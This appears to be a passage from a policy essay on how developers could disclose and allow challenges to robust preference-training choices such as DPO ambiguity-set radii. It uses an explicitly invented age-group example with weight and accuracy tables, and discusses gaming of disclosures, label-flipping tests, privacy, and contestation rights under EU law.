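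No major laboratory appears to have disclosed that it trained a released model with a worst-case preference objective. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes a modified form of ordinary DPO and gives its penalty strength, 0.1, and its learning rate. Researchers at large companies have worked on robust methods. Two of Xu's collaborators on the KLDPO paper were at Google DeepMind, and Wu did the work on Dr. DPO at Alibaba. Their research shows interest in these methods but doesn't show that any product uses them. The lack of disclosure is also weak evidence that nobody uses them, since companies often describe preference training in a few sentences.

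### A disclosure in terms of people

A developer could report the choice in terms that readers can understand without knowing about divergences. Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant's annotators were mostly young adults. The developer let only the shares of age groups vary, with a chi-squared radius of 0.1. At the end of training, the average losses of the four adult groups, from youngest to oldest, were 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. These losses determine the worst-case weights in the last column.

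| Age | Share of training data | Expected share of users | Weight at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 18–34 | 70% | 45% | 59% |
| 35–54 | 20% | 28% | 23% |
| 55–69 | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| 70 and over | 2% | 7% | 4.7% |

The table shows that robust training more than doubled the weight of people aged 70 and over, but that they still count for less than their expected share of users. A published radius would not show this. The developer's first mistake was her choice of reference distribution, and a critic might reasonably ask her to correct it before discussing the radius.

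TPO already computes a weight for each group at every step, so reporting the weights would take almost no extra work. With a method like KLDPO, which does not use groups, the developer could add up the weights on each group's comparisons after training if some annotators had given their ages. For a method that changes users' scores or the wording of data points, there may be no group weights, so the developer would have to report examples of the worst-case changes instead.

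The rest of the disclosure could be short:

- **Smallest group covered.** None of the age groups is large enough for this radius to guarantee a bound on its own average loss. A group with 2% of the data can count for at most 6.4%.
- **Groups absent from the data.** The developer recruited nobody under 18. No radius gives this group any weight.
- **Who decided.** Four members of the training team chose the radius after comparing average accuracy for expected adult users. No panel took part.
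- **How to object.** Any user or organization can request a test or propose another setting. The developer must publish a reasoned answer within 60 days, and an outside reviewer can order a new test.

The developer should also report how the alternatives would have performed. The next table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each version predicts correctly. It includes two averages, one weighted by the age shares in the training data and the other by the age shares expected among adult users.

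| Training | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55–69 | 70+ | Average, data shares | Average, user shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80 | 76 | 68 | 60 | 77.8 | 75.5 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 (chosen) | 79 | 76 | 71 | 64 | 77.5 | 75.8 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 75 | 75 | 73 | 70 | 74.7 | 74.3 |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 69 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| Ordinary, reweighted to expected users | 78 | 77 | 72 | 66 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

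The chosen setting leaves the average user 0.3 percentage points worse off when the average is taken over the training data, but 0.3 points better off when it is taken over expected users. A company that reported only one of these averages could present the same decision as a sacrifice or as a gain with no tradeoff.

An organization for older people could use these figures to make two objections. It could ask for total variation, which would raise accuracy for people over 70 by five points and lower it by one point for each of the other adult groups. That objection is about how much one group should give up for another. Or it could ask the developer to reweight the data, which would help every group except the youngest. The developer might reply that her forecast of users' ages is too uncertain to rely on. Evidence about who signs up could then help settle the dispute.

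She would also have to publish the margins of error. With one held-out comparison from each of 1,000 people over 70, the margin on that group's accuracy is about three points. The two-point gain from reweighting could therefore be due to chance, while the five-point gain from total variation probably is not.

### Gaming, secrecy and privacy

A developer can make a disclosure look better without changing the model. If the developer in this example merged the two oldest groups into "55 and over", the chosen version's lowest accuracy would rise from 64% to about 70%, and the poor result for people over 70 would no longer be visible. She could also train many versions and publish only the alternatives that make her choice look sensible. Fixing the groups and settings before training would prevent much of this. Letting outsiders request results for unlisted groups would help too, because a developer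 who wants to hide a problem cannot know in advance which groups outsiders will name.

An organized group of annotators could also exploit the disclosure by exaggerating its disagreement if it knows that high-loss comparisons gain weight. Jian and Yang tested a related danger by reversing 10% to 40% of the training labels. In one version, the attacker reversed the pairs whose responses the reward model scored furthest apart. Dr. DPO did well with few reversals, and TPO's label component did best with many. The attacker used the reward model's scores and did not need to know the radius. A developer who worries about manipulation would do better to run and report such a test than to rely on keeping the radius secret.

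Companies have legitimate commercial reasons to keep some of this information secret. Expected user shares can reveal which markets a company plans to enter, and detailed results could help a competitor reproduce expensive tuning. A company could publish ranges, delay the most sensitive figures, or show them to an auditor. But commercial secrecy doesn't justify withholding the statement that a 2% group counts for at most 6.4%. Meta published the main settings of its DPO training, which are at least as useful to a competitor as that statement.

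Cost is a better objection to reporting many alternatives, because training a frontier model five times would be impractical. The developer could instead compare settings on a small model and then check one or two on the large one. In Jian and Yang's tests with a 1-billion-parameter model on two processors, reweighting groups added about 3.5 minutes to a DPO run, and using all three parts of TPO added about 15 minutes. Small-model results would be less reliable if the effect of a radius changed with model size, so the developer should state which model produced each figure.

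Privacy is harder to reconcile with protecting small groups. Reporting results by religion, sexuality or disability requires sensitive data, which some people will have good reasons not to provide. Figures for groups below a minimum size are commonly withheld as a precaution, but this hides the groups that ordinary training is most likely to neglect. An independent body could hold the sensitive records, run the tests, and publish only whether a small group's result falls below an agreed standard. It would have to collect the data with consent, and it should list the groups that were too small to test so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a good one.

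### From disclosure to a right to challenge

Disclosure alone would not oblige anyone to respond to a critic who found a better setting. Legal scholars and designers therefore treat the ability to contest a system as more than transparency. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), show that existing rights to contest decisions differ in how fully the law specifies the procedure and the grounds for a challenge. Alfrink and colleagues, in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), want systems to be open to human intervention throughout their lives. They recommend tools for outside scrutiny and ways to request human review and intervention.

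Existing rights to contest decisions are poorly suited to disputes over an ambiguity set. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law lets people contest certain decisions that a computer makes about them without human involvement, such as a refusal of credit, but the choice of a radius is not a decision about any individual. Someone over 70 who gets slightly worse answers may never learn that younger users get better ones. The harm becomes visible only when someone compares many people, so organizations would need the right to object on behalf of a group.

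The AI Act lets companies that build on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules. A complaint could help if the provider had failed to document its objective, but not if the company thought an honestly documented objective was unfair, because Annex XI requires a rationale without setting a standard for a good one.

A workable right to challenge would need such a standard. It could consist of the two limits a panel might set, a minimum weight for small groups and a maximum loss for everyone else. An objector would then only have to show that the model breaches a limit, or that a setting the developer rejected would satisfy both limits and serve the group better. Without agreed limits, the developer can answer almost any objection by saying she weighed the interests differently.

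The person who hears the objection should not be the one who chose the setting. Ordering a company to retrain a released model would often be out of proportion to the harm, but a reviewer could first order it to test a group it had left out, recruit annotators from that group, or change the reference distribution for the next version. In the invented case, the reviewer could tell the developer to reweight the next version's data by age and, with parents' consent, test how well the assistant serves people under 18.
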